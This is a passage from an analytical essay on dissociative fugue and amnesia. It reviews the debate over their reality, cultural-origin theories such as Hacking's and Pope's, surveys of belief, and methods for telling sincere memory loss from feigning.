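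They were less convincing about poorly documented diagnoses. They conceded that some authors had failed to define the disorder properly, but suggested that clinicians often find it obvious from a patient's behaviour. The dispute is about whether those clinicians are right. In an earlier article, *Dissociative Amnesia: Remembrances Under Cover*, Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2024) called it disrespectful to many patients, though not all, to question a condition that doctors can prove is not due to feigning or direct brain damage, but few published reports contain such proof.

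In their rejoinder, Otgaar and colleagues argued that the two-hit hypothesis makes a diagnosis of dissociative amnesia impossible to refute. If physical causes, psychological causes and combinations of the two all count, almost any traumatic memory loss can qualify. They also objected that the hypothesis does not specify when or how the two hits interact. The first objection applies to the hypothesis in its loosest form. Mavroudis and colleagues later proposed a version that suggests a mechanism, and researchers could test what it implies about the timing of concussions.

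The legal setting helps explain why the exchange concentrated on trauma. In *Repressed Memory and Dissociative Amnesia in Court*, Mangiulli, Battista and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 judges, lawyers and prosecutors in Belgium. Of these, 43 knew of court cases involving a claim of dissociative amnesia, and 29 of the 43 said victims were among those who most often made such claims. If a witness says a memory of abuse has returned after twenty years, a court has to decide whether the abuse happened, often with little other evidence.

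### Forgetting an event and losing one's name

Mangiulli and colleagues designed their review to treat loss of identity differently from loss of particular memories. They looked for ordinary forgetting and failure to form the memory only in the 31 cases where patients had lost particular events or short periods. In the largest group, 66 patients had lost their identity along with the memory of their whole life, so these two of the four ordinary explanations did not apply.

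The reviewers were right to leave them out. People forget events they rarely think about, but adults use their own names constantly, and a man who answered to his name last week had certainly stored it. The experiments on misjudged memory don't explain the loss of a name either. Someone can underestimate how much they remember of a summer camp, but a person who can't give their own name is failing to answer a question, not misjudging how much they remember.

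Failure to form memories could still explain why people usually never remember the fugue itself, since someone who wandered for two days without sleep may have stored little of it. This explanation is less plausible for Bourne, who was running a shop during his fugue.

The worry about false memories is also weaker for fugue than for abuse recalled in therapy, because relatives and documents can confirm a name and address, while nobody else may have witnessed the abuse. In the review, 20 of the 29 patients whose case reports mentioned psychotherapy recovered fully, compared with 17 of the other 99. Therapists may be more likely to publish their successes, and hypnosis can produce false details. Even so, a patient who regains the right name and recognises his wife has not merely imagined his past.

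Research on traumatic memory does not settle the question either. In *The weight of evidence regarding the nature of traumatic memories*, another contribution to the 2025 exchange, Mangiulli, Jelicic and colleagues (2025) stress that negative and stressful experiences usually strengthen memory. But that evidence mainly concerns memory of the stressful event itself. A fugue patient with large debts may have forgotten his school and his wedding as well as the debts. Other people's vivid memories of robberies or accidents do not show whether distress can disrupt recall of the rest of a person's life. The research does support the more modest objection that stress alone cannot explain fugue, since most people under severe stress never forget who they are.

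Silence is also harder to explain innocently in cases of identity loss. A woman who chooses not to tell an interviewer about childhood abuse need not be deceiving anyone, but a man who knows his name and tells the police that he doesn't is feigning. There may be intermediate cases, such as FF with his German.

Feigning and undetected brain disorders remain serious possibilities in fugue. A name is easy to withhold, and few of the published reports describe any test for feigning. Full recovery makes permanent brain damage an unlikely cause, but a temporary disturbance such as a seizure is still possible. The word "dissociative" also remains open to objection, because even if a patient is sincere and has a healthy brain, stress may not have caused the amnesia. In a quarter of the reviewed cases, the authors reported no stressful event.

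*A Case of Persistent Generalized Retrograde Autobiographical Amnesia* describes a patient to whom these doubts apply. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the patient lost his memory of his name, his parents' names, his date of birth and his birthplace, and he had not recovered it more than five years later, which ordinary forgetting cannot explain. An MRI scan showed no obvious injury, but his doctor could not exclude a blow to the head during the earthquake. The doctor thought feigning unlikely because the man was eager to learn who he was and had no apparent reward for pretending for so long. As with the man in Dubai, however, a hidden motive was hard to rule out.

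## The view that fugue is a product of its culture

A fugue patient can be sincere and have a healthy brain, yet still have learned from other people how to be ill. Novels, films and doctors all spread the idea that someone under great strain may wander off and forget their own name. A patient who has absorbed this idea need not be pretending. But the claim that fugue is a product of its culture can mean several different things:

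- Culture invents the disorder. Nobody would have a fugue in a society without certain ideas and institutions.
- Culture shapes the disorder. People break down everywhere, and local ideas affect whether they travel, what they forget and how long it lasts.
- Culture decides who gets the diagnosis. The same behaviour occurs in many societies, but only in some do doctors notice it and call it fugue.

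### Albert Dadas and the French epidemic

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking made the best-known historical argument in *Mad Travelers* (1998). He traces fugue as a medical diagnosis to one man, Jean-Albert Dadas, who was born in 1860 and worked for a gas company in Bordeaux. Mikkel Borch-Jacobsen's review of the book, *Mad Travellers*, in the London Review of Books, summarises the case. At 12, Dadas disappeared from the factory where he was an apprentice. When his brother found him in a nearby town, Dadas seemed to wake from a dream. His adult attacks began with migraines and insomnia. He would then set off for a place he had heard of, walking up to 70 kilometres a day, until the police arrested him for vagrancy. He got as far as Algiers, Moscow and Constantinople, and afterwards remembered little of the journeys.

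In 1886 a young doctor, Philippe Tissié, found Dadas weeping in a Bordeaux hospital because he could not stop himself from leaving. Under hypnosis, Dadas described his travels in detail. Rosemary Dinnage, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, writes that these accounts generally proved genuine. William James could not establish as much about Ansel Bourne's missing fortnight. The accuracy of Dadas's accounts shows that he made the journeys, but he may not have forgotten them.

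It is unclear whether Dadas lost his identity on the road. In an earlier article, *Automatisme Ambulatoire*, Hacking writes that these travellers did not know what they were doing "or, in some cases, who they were", so only some of them lost their identity. Dadas told Tissié that he had once sat down by a road and cried, thinking that if his mother had lived he would have gone to the fair. If he thought this at the time, he still knew during the fugue that his mother was dead.

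The same article describes the typical traveller as a humble, decent man who remained so on his journey. That would be an example of character persisting, but the doctors who wrote up these cases usually met the men only after their journeys.

Tissié published his study in 1887 and diagnosed hysteria, a broad category that then covered many symptoms without a visible physical cause. Jean-Martin Charcot, the leading neurologist in Paris, soon presented another traveller, a 37-year-old delivery man who made much shorter journeys. Charcot called the condition "ambulatory automatism" and considered it a hidden form of epilepsy. Many more cases followed. According to the University of Virginia Press, which published Hacking's book, the epidemic spread from Bordeaux through France to Italy, Germany and Russia.

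Hacking dates the end of the epidemic to a congress of psychiatrists and neurologists in Nantes in 1909. By then doctors described fugue as a feature of other illnesses, such as epilepsy, melancholia and dementia praecox, an early name for schizophrenia. One reader of Borch-Jacobsen's review objected that hysteria had disappeared because brain research revealed the real illnesses behind it. Borch-Jacobsen replied that the electroencephalogram, the main test for detecting many of those illnesses, did not yet exist. Changes in medical opinion therefore explain the decline better than improved testing does.

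### Hacking's four conditions

Hacking calls fugue a transient mental illness, meaning one that appears at a particular time and place and later fades. He compares such illnesses to species that can live only in a certain ecological niche and describes four conditions that make up the niche.

| Condition | What it requires | Fugue in France |
|---|---|---|
| A place in medical classification | Doctors can fit the behaviour into categories they already use | Fugue fell between hysteria and epilepsy, which doctors were already studying closely |
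| Cultural polarity | The behaviour lies between something people admire and something they condemn | Tourism was becoming popular, while vagrancy caused public alarm |
| Observability | Other people can detect the behaviour and see it as abnormal | Police checked identity papers, so they soon found men who had strayed from home |
| Release | The illness offers an escape that the person could not otherwise have | A working man could leave his job and family without taking much of the blame |

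The diagnosis was rare in Britain and America partly because fugues were harder to observe there. Neither country had France's identity checks or a conscript army looking for absent men, and a man who vanished might have emigrated or gone west. Bourne's case fits this explanation, since he saw no doctor until his fugue had ended.

British and American doctors also had other names for such patients. In a paper on mid-nineteenth-century Britain, Hacking describes "double consciousness" as a well-defined diagnosis that was considered rare but appeared steadily in case reports. American doctors preferred to diagnose multiple personality. A British or American Dadas could therefore have been recorded under another label, or not recorded at all. This is good evidence that culture affects who gets the diagnosis. But Bourne's case counts against the claim that the French niche created the behaviour.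 He disappeared in January 1887, the year Tissié's study came out, so he could hardly have been copying the French patients.

The release that fugue offered can explain why the travellers were men of a certain class. The historian Roy Porter, in *Fugue-itive minds and bodies* (Times Higher Education, 1999), describes them as mostly craftsmen and clerks, too poor for grand tours and too conventional for a life on the road. He also notes that Dadas never left without his identity papers and some cash. This could mean that Dadas planned his escapes, but he had been arrested for vagrancy and might have taken his papers out of habit.

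Borch-Jacobsen would add a fifth condition, that the illness must excuse the patient from responsibility. He argues that shell shock spread among soldiers in the First World War because British military doctors accepted it as a real illness, which could save a man from the firing squad. He defends cultural polarity, though he admits it may seem "a little arbitrary and far-fetched". It is also hard to test, because almost any behaviour resembles both something people admire and something they condemn.

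The theory explains an epidemic better than an individual case. Brossard (2019), who proposes an extended version in *Social Science & Medicine*, says the theory lacks a convincing definition of transient mental illness and an account of how individuals fall ill. Other gas workers in Bordeaux lived under the same police and medical theories but did not walk to Moscow as Dadas did. Dadas had fallen out of a tree and hit his head when he was eight, which Hacking concedes may have contributed to his illness.

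### Whether the travellers had a real illness

Hacking does not accuse Dadas or Tissié of faking. He thinks some of the travellers had epilepsy or brain damage, and that the rest suffered from fugues. He thinks doctors of the time were justified in regarding hysterical fugue as a real mental illness, given what they knew, but he denies that it was one. He relies on the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who defined the real as what all investigators are fated to agree on in the end. Since doctors no longer diagnose hysterical fugue, Hacking concludes that it is not a real mental illness, though he allows that it could become one again.

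This argument is weak, because Peirce's definition concerns the final result of inquiry, and medical opinion in 1909 or 1998 was not final. Dadas's migraines and journeys happened, whatever caused them, and Borch-Jacobsen objects that something can be both artificial and real, like a computer.

It is also doubtful that fugue disappeared. In a review of Hacking's *Mad Travelers* with the same title as the book, Cooper (1999) points out that American psychiatric manuals listed fugue in 1945 and 1952. Hacking attributed its inclusion in the manuals since 1980 to lobbying by supporters of multiple personality, but that cannot explain the earlier entries. Cooper also cites a prevalence estimate of 0.2%, which is weak evidence.

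Clinicians provide more direct evidence. In Littlewood and Dinnage (2000), an exchange of letters, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Roland Littlewood writes that British police quite often bring people who cannot say who they are to hospitals, especially those near mainline stations. The series from St Thomas' Hospital later documented many such patients. The behaviour continued after the epidemic of diagnoses ended around 1909. Hacking himself had written in the earlier article that the condition was "not quite extinct".

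His evidence that Tissié influenced Dadas is stronger. Tissié was interested in dreams, and Dadas began to report many. Tissié was also a keen cyclist, and Dadas, who had always travelled on foot, moved his legs in one dream as if pedalling. Hacking describes hypnotist and patient as "extremely accommodating to each other's needs and expectations". This suggests that the treatment shaped some of the symptoms. Tissié cannot have caused the travelling, however, because Dadas first ran away about fourteen years before they met.

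### A prize for a case from before 1800

The Harvard psychiatrist Harrison Pope and his colleagues base a separate argument on what is missing from old books. They reason that natural conditions such as depression, hallucinations and dementia appear in writing from every age, so dissociative amnesia should too if it is natural. *Is dissociative amnesia a culture-bound syndrome?* (Pope, Poliakoff and colleagues, 2006) describes their offer of 1,000 dollars to the first person who could find a case from before 1800. They advertised the offer in print and on more than 30 websites and discussion groups, in three languages, and accepted both fiction and non-fiction.

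According to Harvard Magazine's *Repressed Memory*, a winning entry had to describe someone who could not recall a traumatic event and later recovered the memory. Ordinary forgetting, amnesia for early childhood, and memory loss with a biological cause did not count. The team received more than 100 replies, which drew on works in Latin, Greek, Arabic, Sanskrit and Chinese as well as modern European languages, and rejected them all. Nineteenth-century examples were easy to find. In Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, for instance, Dr. Manette forgets that he is a physician after his imprisonment in the Bastille.

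Pope and colleagues concluded that dissociative amnesia is a culture-bound syndrome, an illness confined to particular societies, and that it dates from the nineteenth century. Pope suspects that Romanticism made the idea attractive and psychoanalysis and Hollywood later sustained it. He notes that a flashback is an ideal way for a film to reveal a childhood trauma.

Shortly after the study came out, the team awarded the prize for *Nina*, an opera by Dalayrac and Marsollier first performed in Paris in 1786. Nina sees her lover lying apparently dead after a duel. She forgets this and waits for him every day at the same spot. When he returns alive, she seems to recognise him, then doubts who he is, and slowly accepts him. Pope said the team's cut-off date was a few years off but the argument still held, because believers in repressed memory would have to explain "its absence for thousands of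 years".

Goldsmith, Cheit and Wood (2009), in *Evidence of Dissociative Amnesia in Science and Literature*, criticized both the contest and the conclusion. They said that Pope's team had not fully described the entries or its reasons for rejecting them, and that its readings of the literature were highly questionable. They offered further examples from before 1800. They also interpreted the contest as a symptom of a culture that denies trauma, but that point concerns motives and does not affect the inference from the missing texts. According to Brown University (2009), where Cheit worked, the same journal issue carried a response from Pope's team and a rebuttal by the critics. In the rebuttal's title, the critics accused Pope's team of "ignoring Nina".

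### What missing texts can show

Goldsmith and colleagues wrote that literature can no more prove or disprove traumatic amnesia than it can "the existence of bacteria or dragons". The comparison with bacteria is unfair to Pope, because seeing bacteria requires a microscope, whereas anyone can notice that a neighbour no longer remembers his wife. As Pope points out, people described hallucinations for centuries without knowing what caused them. A complete absence of cases from literature would therefore be some evidence against a natural disorder.

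The strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts a search should find if the disorder has always existed. For each account, someone must have had the condition, another person must have written about it, the text must have survived, and a contestant must have known it and persuaded the judges. If such searches would turn up three acceptable accounts on average, the chance of finding none would be only about 5%. If the average were half an account, the chance would be about 61%, and finding none would be very weak evidence that the disorder is new.

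Depression and hallucinations are common, so their presence in old books is weak evidence of how often a rare condition would appear there. A better check would be the same contest for a rare disorder that nobody thinks is cultural, such as transient global amnesia. If that contest also turned up no cases, the method would be too weak to support Pope's conclusion.

The success of *Nina* shows that the original search missed at least one case. It does not refute the idea of a cultural origin, because an opera from 1786 could belong to the early Romantic movement that Pope holds responsible. But a theory is harder to refute if its starting date can move when an earlier case appears. *Dr. Coons and Dr. Chu Reply*, a letter criticising a different study by Pope, dates published reports of dissociative disorders back to 1791. That is also before the cut-off, though "dissociative disorders" covers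 more than amnesia for a trauma.

Old descriptions are also imperfect evidence, because they can record what people believed as well as what they saw. A History News Network discussion of the contest points out that plenty of old literature describes demon possession, which does not make possession a natural phenomenon.

The contest is mainly evidence about repressed memory, not fugue, because a winning case had to involve a forgotten traumatic event. Bourne's case would not have won, since James recorded no such event. The case of P.N., the young man in Toronto who forgot his grandfather's funeral and later remembered it, might have. Harvard Magazine reports that the early texts included people who forgot "even their own identities". It gives no examples, and some of these people may have been under a spell or physically ill. Even so, the idea of forgetting who one is seems to be older than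 1800.

### Belief in dissociative amnesia

If people learn this kind of illness from those around them, belief in it should be common, and surveys suggest that it is. In *Believing in Dissociative Amnesia Relates to Claiming it*, Mangiulli, Jelicic and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 1,017 people, most of them recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks. About 62% agreed that people with amnesia for trauma unconsciously block their memories for many years before recovering them. Nearly half agreed that people with dissociative amnesia can develop new identities.

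In the same survey, 102 people said they had once lost memories for purely psychological reasons, and 13 of them said the loss had been complete. Some of their descriptions sound like ordinary lapses, such as forgetting an exam topic or a birthday because of "mental stress". Of the 102, 76% believed in unconscious blocking, compared with 61% of the other participants.

This link partly results from the survey's design. The researchers counted an amnesia as dissociative when the participant blamed it on shock, trauma or stress, and anyone who did so already believed that such things can erase memories. The experience of amnesia could also have led to the belief rather than resulted from it. Agreement with the statement about new identities, the one closest to fugue, did not differ significantly between those who reported dissociative amnesia (43%) and the rest (48%).

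Therapists hold similar beliefs. Radcliffe and Patihis (2025) questioned 178 British mental health professionals and 419 members of the public for *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs in unconscious repression*. Some of the professionals practised EMDR, a treatment in which patients think about a traumatic memory while making eye movements or following taps or sounds. The table gives the share who agreed, at least slightly, that dissociative amnesia "prevents a person from recalling traumatic experiences".

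| Group | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 91% |
| Therapists not focused on trauma | 84% |
| EMDR therapists | 90% |
| Other trauma-focused therapists | 96% |

These figures probably overstate belief in the disorder. The statement is close to a definition, so someone could agree with it just because they know what the term means. When Radcliffe and Patihis asked the professionals about the scientific evidence for dissociative amnesia, more than 40% of those who answered had no opinion. The professionals also volunteered for the survey, and the last group in the table had only 24 members.

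A therapist who expects amnesia could influence a patient much as Tissié influenced Dadas, for example by encouraging the patient to report more gaps in their memory. But a man the police find at a railway station has usually lost his name before he meets a therapist. If belief helps to start a fugue, the patient's own belief is therefore more likely to matter than the therapist's. In the British public sample, 47% named television or films as a source of what they knew about memory, but no survey has measured what fugue patients believed before they became ill.

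### Cases from other countries

Doctors have reported fugues outside Europe and North America. Igwe (2013), in *Dissociative fugue symptoms in a 28-year-old male Nigerian medical student*, describes a final-year student who was studying alone one night when he saw a human skeleton reading at the same table. The room seemed to turn and become unreal. Two days later he found himself at his younger brother's house, 634 kilometres away, with no idea how he had paid for the journey or where he had slept. He had been repeating examinations, and the brother who paid his bills had threatened to stop. Six months later he still could not remember the two days.

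The case has clear limits. An electroencephalogram showed no seizure activity, but the patient could not afford a brain scan and the hospital could not test for drugs. The report does not mention him forgetting his name, and his brother found him exhausted but alert. The patient was also a final-year medical student who may well have read about fugue, so the case is poor evidence that fugue arises without cultural influence.

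The patients from Japan and the man in Dubai count against any claim that fugue depends on the particular conditions of France in the 1890s. But they all come from modern societies with access to films about amnesia, and their doctors used internationally known diagnoses. The disorder could have occurred independently in each country, or the idea of it could have spread to all of them.

Comparisons over time better support the claim that culture shapes fugue. Hacking found no women among the French travellers, and women of the period rarely took to the roads alone. At St Thomas' a century later, about a quarter of the patients with psychogenic amnesia were women, although not all of them had wandered. Dadas repeatedly left home for places whose names he had heard, while many of the London patients lost their identities for only a few hours or days. Differences in which patients reached a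 doctor could explain some of this contrast. Littlewood adds that social context shapes every mental illness, including depression, so its influence on fugue does not make fugue less real than other psychiatric conditions.

To test whether fugue is a product of culture, researchers would need cases among people who had never heard that a shock can erase a person's memory of the past. Few such communities now exist, so the best evidence is likely to come from old court, parish and hospital records. Pope's contest allowed such sources, but its rules would have excluded a traveller who forgot his name without forgetting a trauma.

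## How sincere memory loss might be told from feigning

Someone could learn from a film how to lose his name or how to pretend he has lost it, so cultural influence doesn't show whether a patient is sincere. Alfahal and colleagues list "volitional" causes of amnesia among those doctors must rule out before diagnosing fugue. Clinical impressions are a poor way to rule out feigning.

Psychiatrists' impressions can be badly wrong, as they were with Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy. At the start of the Nuremberg trials, Hess claimed to remember nothing of his personal and political life before the Second World War. According to Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, the psychiatrists who examined him unanimously declared the loss genuine. Some weeks later, Hess realised that he could not answer the charges against him while claiming to have forgotten everything, and he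 told the tribunal that he had been feigning. His confession is open to some doubt, because by then he wanted the court to think his memory was sound and so had a reason to exaggerate how much he had controlled it.

Some doctors look for signs of feigning in the amnesia itself. They expect genuine amnesia to have blurred edges and contain "islands" of memory, so they suspect feigning when the gap is complete and starts and ends abruptly. This rule suits head injury and drunkenness better than fugue, which often begins and ends suddenly. By this rule, P.N. would seem genuine because he remembered his courier job, but Ansel Bourne would seem to be feigning.

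Questionnaires can have a similar flaw. The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology lists 75 symptoms that real patients seldom have, and examiners suspect feigning in anyone who reports 17 or more. One of these symptoms is sometimes being unable to remember the names and faces of close relatives. NN, who did not recognise his wife, could truthfully have reported it.

### Scores below chance

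Forced-choice symptom validity testing can give much clearer evidence of feigning. The examiner asks about things the patient claims to have forgotten and offers two equally plausible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess and should get about half right. Someone who is pretending may avoid the right answers so often that he scores worse than chance.

Suppose the police have traced a fugue patient's sister, but nobody has told him anything about his life yet. She supplies 25 facts, and the examiner turns each into a two-choice question, such as whether his first school was in Leeds or Hull. If he is guessing, the probability that he gets *k* or fewer right is:

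P(*k* or fewer right) = [C(25, 0) + C(25, 1) + … + C(25, *k*)] / 2²⁵

Here C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions he gets right, and 2²⁵ is the number of possible patterns of right and wrong answers.

| Right answers out of 25 | Probability for someone who is guessing |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 21% |
| 8 or fewer | 5.4% |
| 7 or fewer | 2.2% |
| 5 or fewer | 0.2% |

By the usual 5% standard, a score must be 7 or lower to count as below chance. Only about one in 500 people who guessed would score 5 or lower, so a patient who scores that low almost certainly knew many of the answers and avoided them.

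Clinicians have not always accepted that a below-chance score shows feigning. When a patient known as G.H. scored below chance on some tests, Fujiwara and colleagues wrote that without a confession they could not conclude the patient was simulating. Mangiulli and colleagues object that forensic neuropsychologists generally treat such a score as a "smoking gun". Their case is stronger, because if a defender of blocked retrieval suggests that an unconscious process steered G.H. away from the right answers, the theory could then explain any score.

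Weaker scores should be interpreted more cautiously. Jelicic describes Randy, a 29-year-old who claimed complete amnesia for stabbing his girlfriend to death. Investigators reconstructed the crime from blood spatter, wounds and other physical evidence, and kept the details from him and his lawyer. Jelicic wrote 25 two-choice questions and gave them to ten forensic psychologists, who found one answer more plausible than the other in five of the questions. Randy answered the remaining 20 and got 14 wrong.

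The probability that someone who is guessing would score that low is 5.8%. Jelicic mistakenly concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that Randy's amnesia was genuine. The probability that he was guessing, given his score, also depends on how common feigning is. Suppose half of all feigners score this low. About 10% of the low scorers will then be sincere if half the people who take the test are feigning, and about 51% if only one in ten is. The court also had other reasons to disbelieve Randy, including a score of 32 on the symptom questionnaire.

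### Why a normal score does not prove sincerity

Many feigners score in the normal range. Merckelbach, Hauer and Rassin (2002), in *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder*, had 20 students commit a mock crime and then feign complete amnesia for it. On a 15-question test, 40% scored below chance. Jelicic, Merckelbach and van Bergen (2004), in *Symptom validity testing of feigned amnesia for a mock crime*, tested 39 students with 25 questions, and 59% scored below chance. They also mixed in 25 bogus questions with no right answer, to make it harder for students to balance right and wrong answers.

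Both experiments found that students who understood how the test worked were no more likely to score at chance. Explicit coaching, however, lets feigners avoid detection. Verschuere, Meijer and Crombez (2008), in *Symptom Validity Testing for the detection of simulated amnesia*, tested people on their own identities, which makes their experiment the closest to fugue. The test detected 58% of the 19 uncoached feigners and none of the 19 whom the researchers had told not to score below chance.

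A coached feigner tries to give a random mixture of right and wrong answers, but people are bad at imitating chance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2018), in *Resistance to coaching in forced-choice testing*, therefore looked at how often examinees switched between right and wrong answers, and found that this helped distinguish informed guilty participants from innocent ones. But feigners who learn about this check can try to beat it too.

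Other standard tests are less useful for fugue because they measure memory for new material, while fugue affects memory of the past. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the examinee studies 50 simple drawings and then picks each one out from a pair. Patients with real memory disorders usually do well, so a score below 45 on the later trials suggests feigning. But most fugue patients can learn new material, and someone pretending to have lost only his past has no reason to fail. A normal score is almost no evidence of whether he remembers his name. Yet this was the most common test in the few published case reports that investigated feigning.

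Combining several tests catches more feigners. In *Detection of feigned crime-related amnesia*, Giger, Merten and colleagues (2010) tried seven instruments on 60 participants, some of whom answered honestly while others feigned amnesia for a mock crime. Only three of the feigners who had been warned not to exaggerate escaped detection. But students told to feign may claim broader memory problems than a patient who says only that he has forgotten who he is.

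### Signs of hidden recognition

Some tests are designed to detect recognition that the person does not report. In a concealed information test, the examiner presents one meaningful item among several irrelevant ones, such as a patient's real surname among four others. People tend to react more strongly to an item they recognise, and may sweat slightly, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites a meta-analysis of laboratory studies that found an average effect of 1.55 standard deviations for skin conductance and 0.89 for heart rate.

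Electrodes on the scalp can also record the P300, a brain wave that follows a rare or meaningful stimulus by about a third of a second or more. *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test are less affected by depth* (Gamer and Berti, 2012) tested 20 people a week after a mock crime. Skin responses were larger for central details than for peripheral ones, while the P300 depended less on how deeply people had processed a detail. The P300 might therefore be better than skin responses for detecting memory of minor facts about a patient's life. Researchers can also test identity directly. *Concealed semantic and episodic autobiographical memory electrified* (Ganis and Schendan, 2013) used participants' own dates of birth.

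Another possible sign is implicit memory, such as FF's knowledge of German. It can show up as priming, in which encountering a word or picture makes it easier to process later.

All these methods can show that a patient has kept some information, provided nobody has told it to him since the amnesia began. That would suggest that the memory was formed and not permanently lost. It would not show that he is lying, because a feigner and a patient with blocked retrieval would both still have the memory.

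In *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012) tested patients who reported that one of their identities did not know certain facts that another did, such as a favourite food. While in the identity that reported not knowing, the patients pressed one button for three words they had just learned and another for all other words, including the "unknown" facts. If they truly did not recognise these facts, they should have rejected them as quickly as irrelevant words.

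The nine patients were about 26 milliseconds slower to reject the supposedly unknown facts, and so were 23 amateur actors simulating the disorder. The difference was about 3 milliseconds for 27 controls, to whom the corresponding words had no special meaning. The patients evidently recognised something, but their reaction times could not show whether they were aware of it.

A pure retrieval block would leave these indirect signs intact, but active suppression may weaken them. *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences* (Hu, Bergström and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people tried to keep pictures of objects out of mind. People usually identify a picture more easily if they have seen it before, but this advantage was smaller for the suppressed objects. In another experiment, participants took a ring from a professor's mailbox and then tried to suppress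 the memory during a brain-wave test. Their early response to the word "ring" was much weaker than that of participants who had also taken the ring but did not suppress the memory.

A weak response is therefore also ambiguous, because the memory may be gone, the patient may be suppressing it without knowing, or a feigner may be deliberately keeping it out of mind. But suppression also increased a later brain response in the guilty participants, and the researchers could still identify individuals accurately by combining the two responses.

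### A scan of deliberate pretending

Kikuchi and colleagues compared amnesia with feigning in the same man. After patient 1 recovered his memory, they scanned him again while he pretended not to know the faces he had previously been unable to recognise. According to Marsh and colleagues, pretending increased activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides. It did not increase activity in the right anterior dorsolateral region, which had been more active during the amnesia, or reduce activity in the hippocampus. Two later studies, whose teams largely overlapped with each other, also found activity on the left side of the frontal lobe when people feigned poor memory.

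This is some evidence that he had not been pretending all along. But he was one man following an instruction, with no police or creditors to deceive and no time to practise, and someone who had kept up the pretence for weeks might show a different pattern. Marsh and colleagues also describe the two patterns without reporting a direct statistical comparison between the scans.

A more serious problem is that people can feign in different ways. A feigner might recognise each face and give a false answer, as patient 1 may have done, or might try not to think about the person at all. In Think/No-Think experiments, people who deliberately suppress a memory activate the same right prefrontal region that was active during patient 1's amnesia. A scan might therefore distinguish lying about a memory from suppressing it, but fail to distinguish a genuine patient from a feigner who suppresses the memory.

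### How common feigning is

Most figures on claimed amnesia come from criminal cases. Mangiulli and colleagues cite a study by Cima and colleagues in which 72 of 308 forensic inpatients, or 23%, claimed total or partial amnesia for their crimes. Most had committed violent offences. Jelicic reports similar rates from older studies, such as 16 of 51 people convicted of homicide and 60 of 207 people serving life sentences.

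These figures count everyone who claimed amnesia, including offenders who may have been too drunk to form a memory, so they do not measure how often fugue is feigned. The offenders usually claimed to have forgotten a single event, which could help their defence. Someone who withholds his name in a hospital may escape his debts, but he also gives up his home, money and family, at least for a time.

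Rates of feigning vary widely even when researchers test for it. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of people claiming compensation had abnormal scores on tests of effort. For hospital patients with dissociative amnesia, the most relevant figure comes from Kritchevsky's series, in which one of the ten patients admitted to faking. By the standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.3% to 45%, and other patients may have feigned without admitting it.

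### Between lying and forgetting

Michael Kopelman thinks it is too simple to class amnesia as either sincere or feigned. In his view, conscious and unconscious motives lie on a continuum, and a patient can move along it, for example by starting to exaggerate a real loss.

Kopelman's team heard remarks from patients at St Thomas' that seem to fall between the extremes. As Jarrett reports, one patient compared the memory loss to "a box locked away" and did not really want to open it. Another knew the memories were there but could not access them. The team took such comments as support for a deliberate element in the amnesia.

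The two remarks describe different problems, however. The first patient might have been able to remember with effort, while the second had apparently tried and failed. Neither was necessarily lying. A man who avoids thinking about his past can truthfully say that nothing comes to mind, but he would mislead his doctor if he said he had tried everything. Doctors should therefore ask separately what a patient knows, what he can recall when he tries, and what he is choosing not to say.

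Kopelman's continuum is plausible, but it can make a diagnosis hard to refute. If a below-chance score is taken only to mean that the patient is nearer the conscious end, no result could show that he was feigning. The continuum is more useful if it predicts changes over time, such as a score that falls below chance only after a compensation claim begins.

### A study that could separate the explanations

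Doctors need to tell feigners from people with real amnesia, but many experiments on feigning compare feigners only with people whose memory is normal. Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues (2019), in *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia*, had 40 volunteers stab a mannequin, then told half of them to feign amnesia. Computer models that analysed how participants moved a mouse while answering questions identified the feigners with 85% to 92% accuracy. The honest participants remembered the stabbing, so the experiment did not test whether the models could tell feigned amnesia from real amnesia.

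A better study would recruit patients at several hospitals as soon as they arrived, before anyone had told them about their past. Relatives would privately supply facts and photographs. The comparison groups in *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder* (Huntjens, Peters and colleagues, 2006) are a useful model: normal controls, instructed simulators, and people who had to guess because they had never seen the material. A fugue study would also need patients with retrograde amnesia from brain damage, coached feigners rewarded for succeeding, and people who suppress their memories without lying about them.

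Everyone would take a forced-choice test and a concealed information test about their own past. In a scanner, they would also see forgotten acquaintances, remembered acquaintances and strangers. The examiners would not know who belonged to which group, and the researchers would publish their predictions in advance:

| Explanation | Forced-choice score | Hidden recognition during the amnesia | Change in hidden recognition after recovery |
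|---|---|---|---|
| The memory is permanently lost | Near chance | Absent | None, unless the patient relearns the facts |
| Retrieval is blocked | Near chance, or above it if implicit memory guides the guesses | Present | Little |
| The patient is suppressing the memory | Near chance | Present but weak | Stronger |
| The patient is feigning without coaching | Often below chance | Present | Little |
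| The patient is feigning with coaching | Near chance, perhaps with too many switches | Present, unless he also suppresses the memory | Little, unless he had been suppressing it |

A sincere patient with blocked retrieval and a well-coached feigner could still produce nearly the same test results, so researchers would need other evidence to tell them apart. They could check phone records and spending during the fugue for signs that the patient had used knowledge he or she claimed to have lost. Once relatives had identified the patient, researchers could also look into the patient's debts and legal troubles. After recovery, they could offer each patient a confidential interview with no penalty for admitting to feigning.

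## What it is not to know who one is

Suppose a patient is sincere, and the police find out his name and tell him. If he believes them, he can now answer when asked who he is, but the life that goes with the name may still seem like a stranger's. Kikuchi's patient 1 learned his name from an identity card before most of his memories returned. Philosophers who study the word "I" have worked out in some detail what a person in this position knows and what he lacks.

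### The amnesiac in the library

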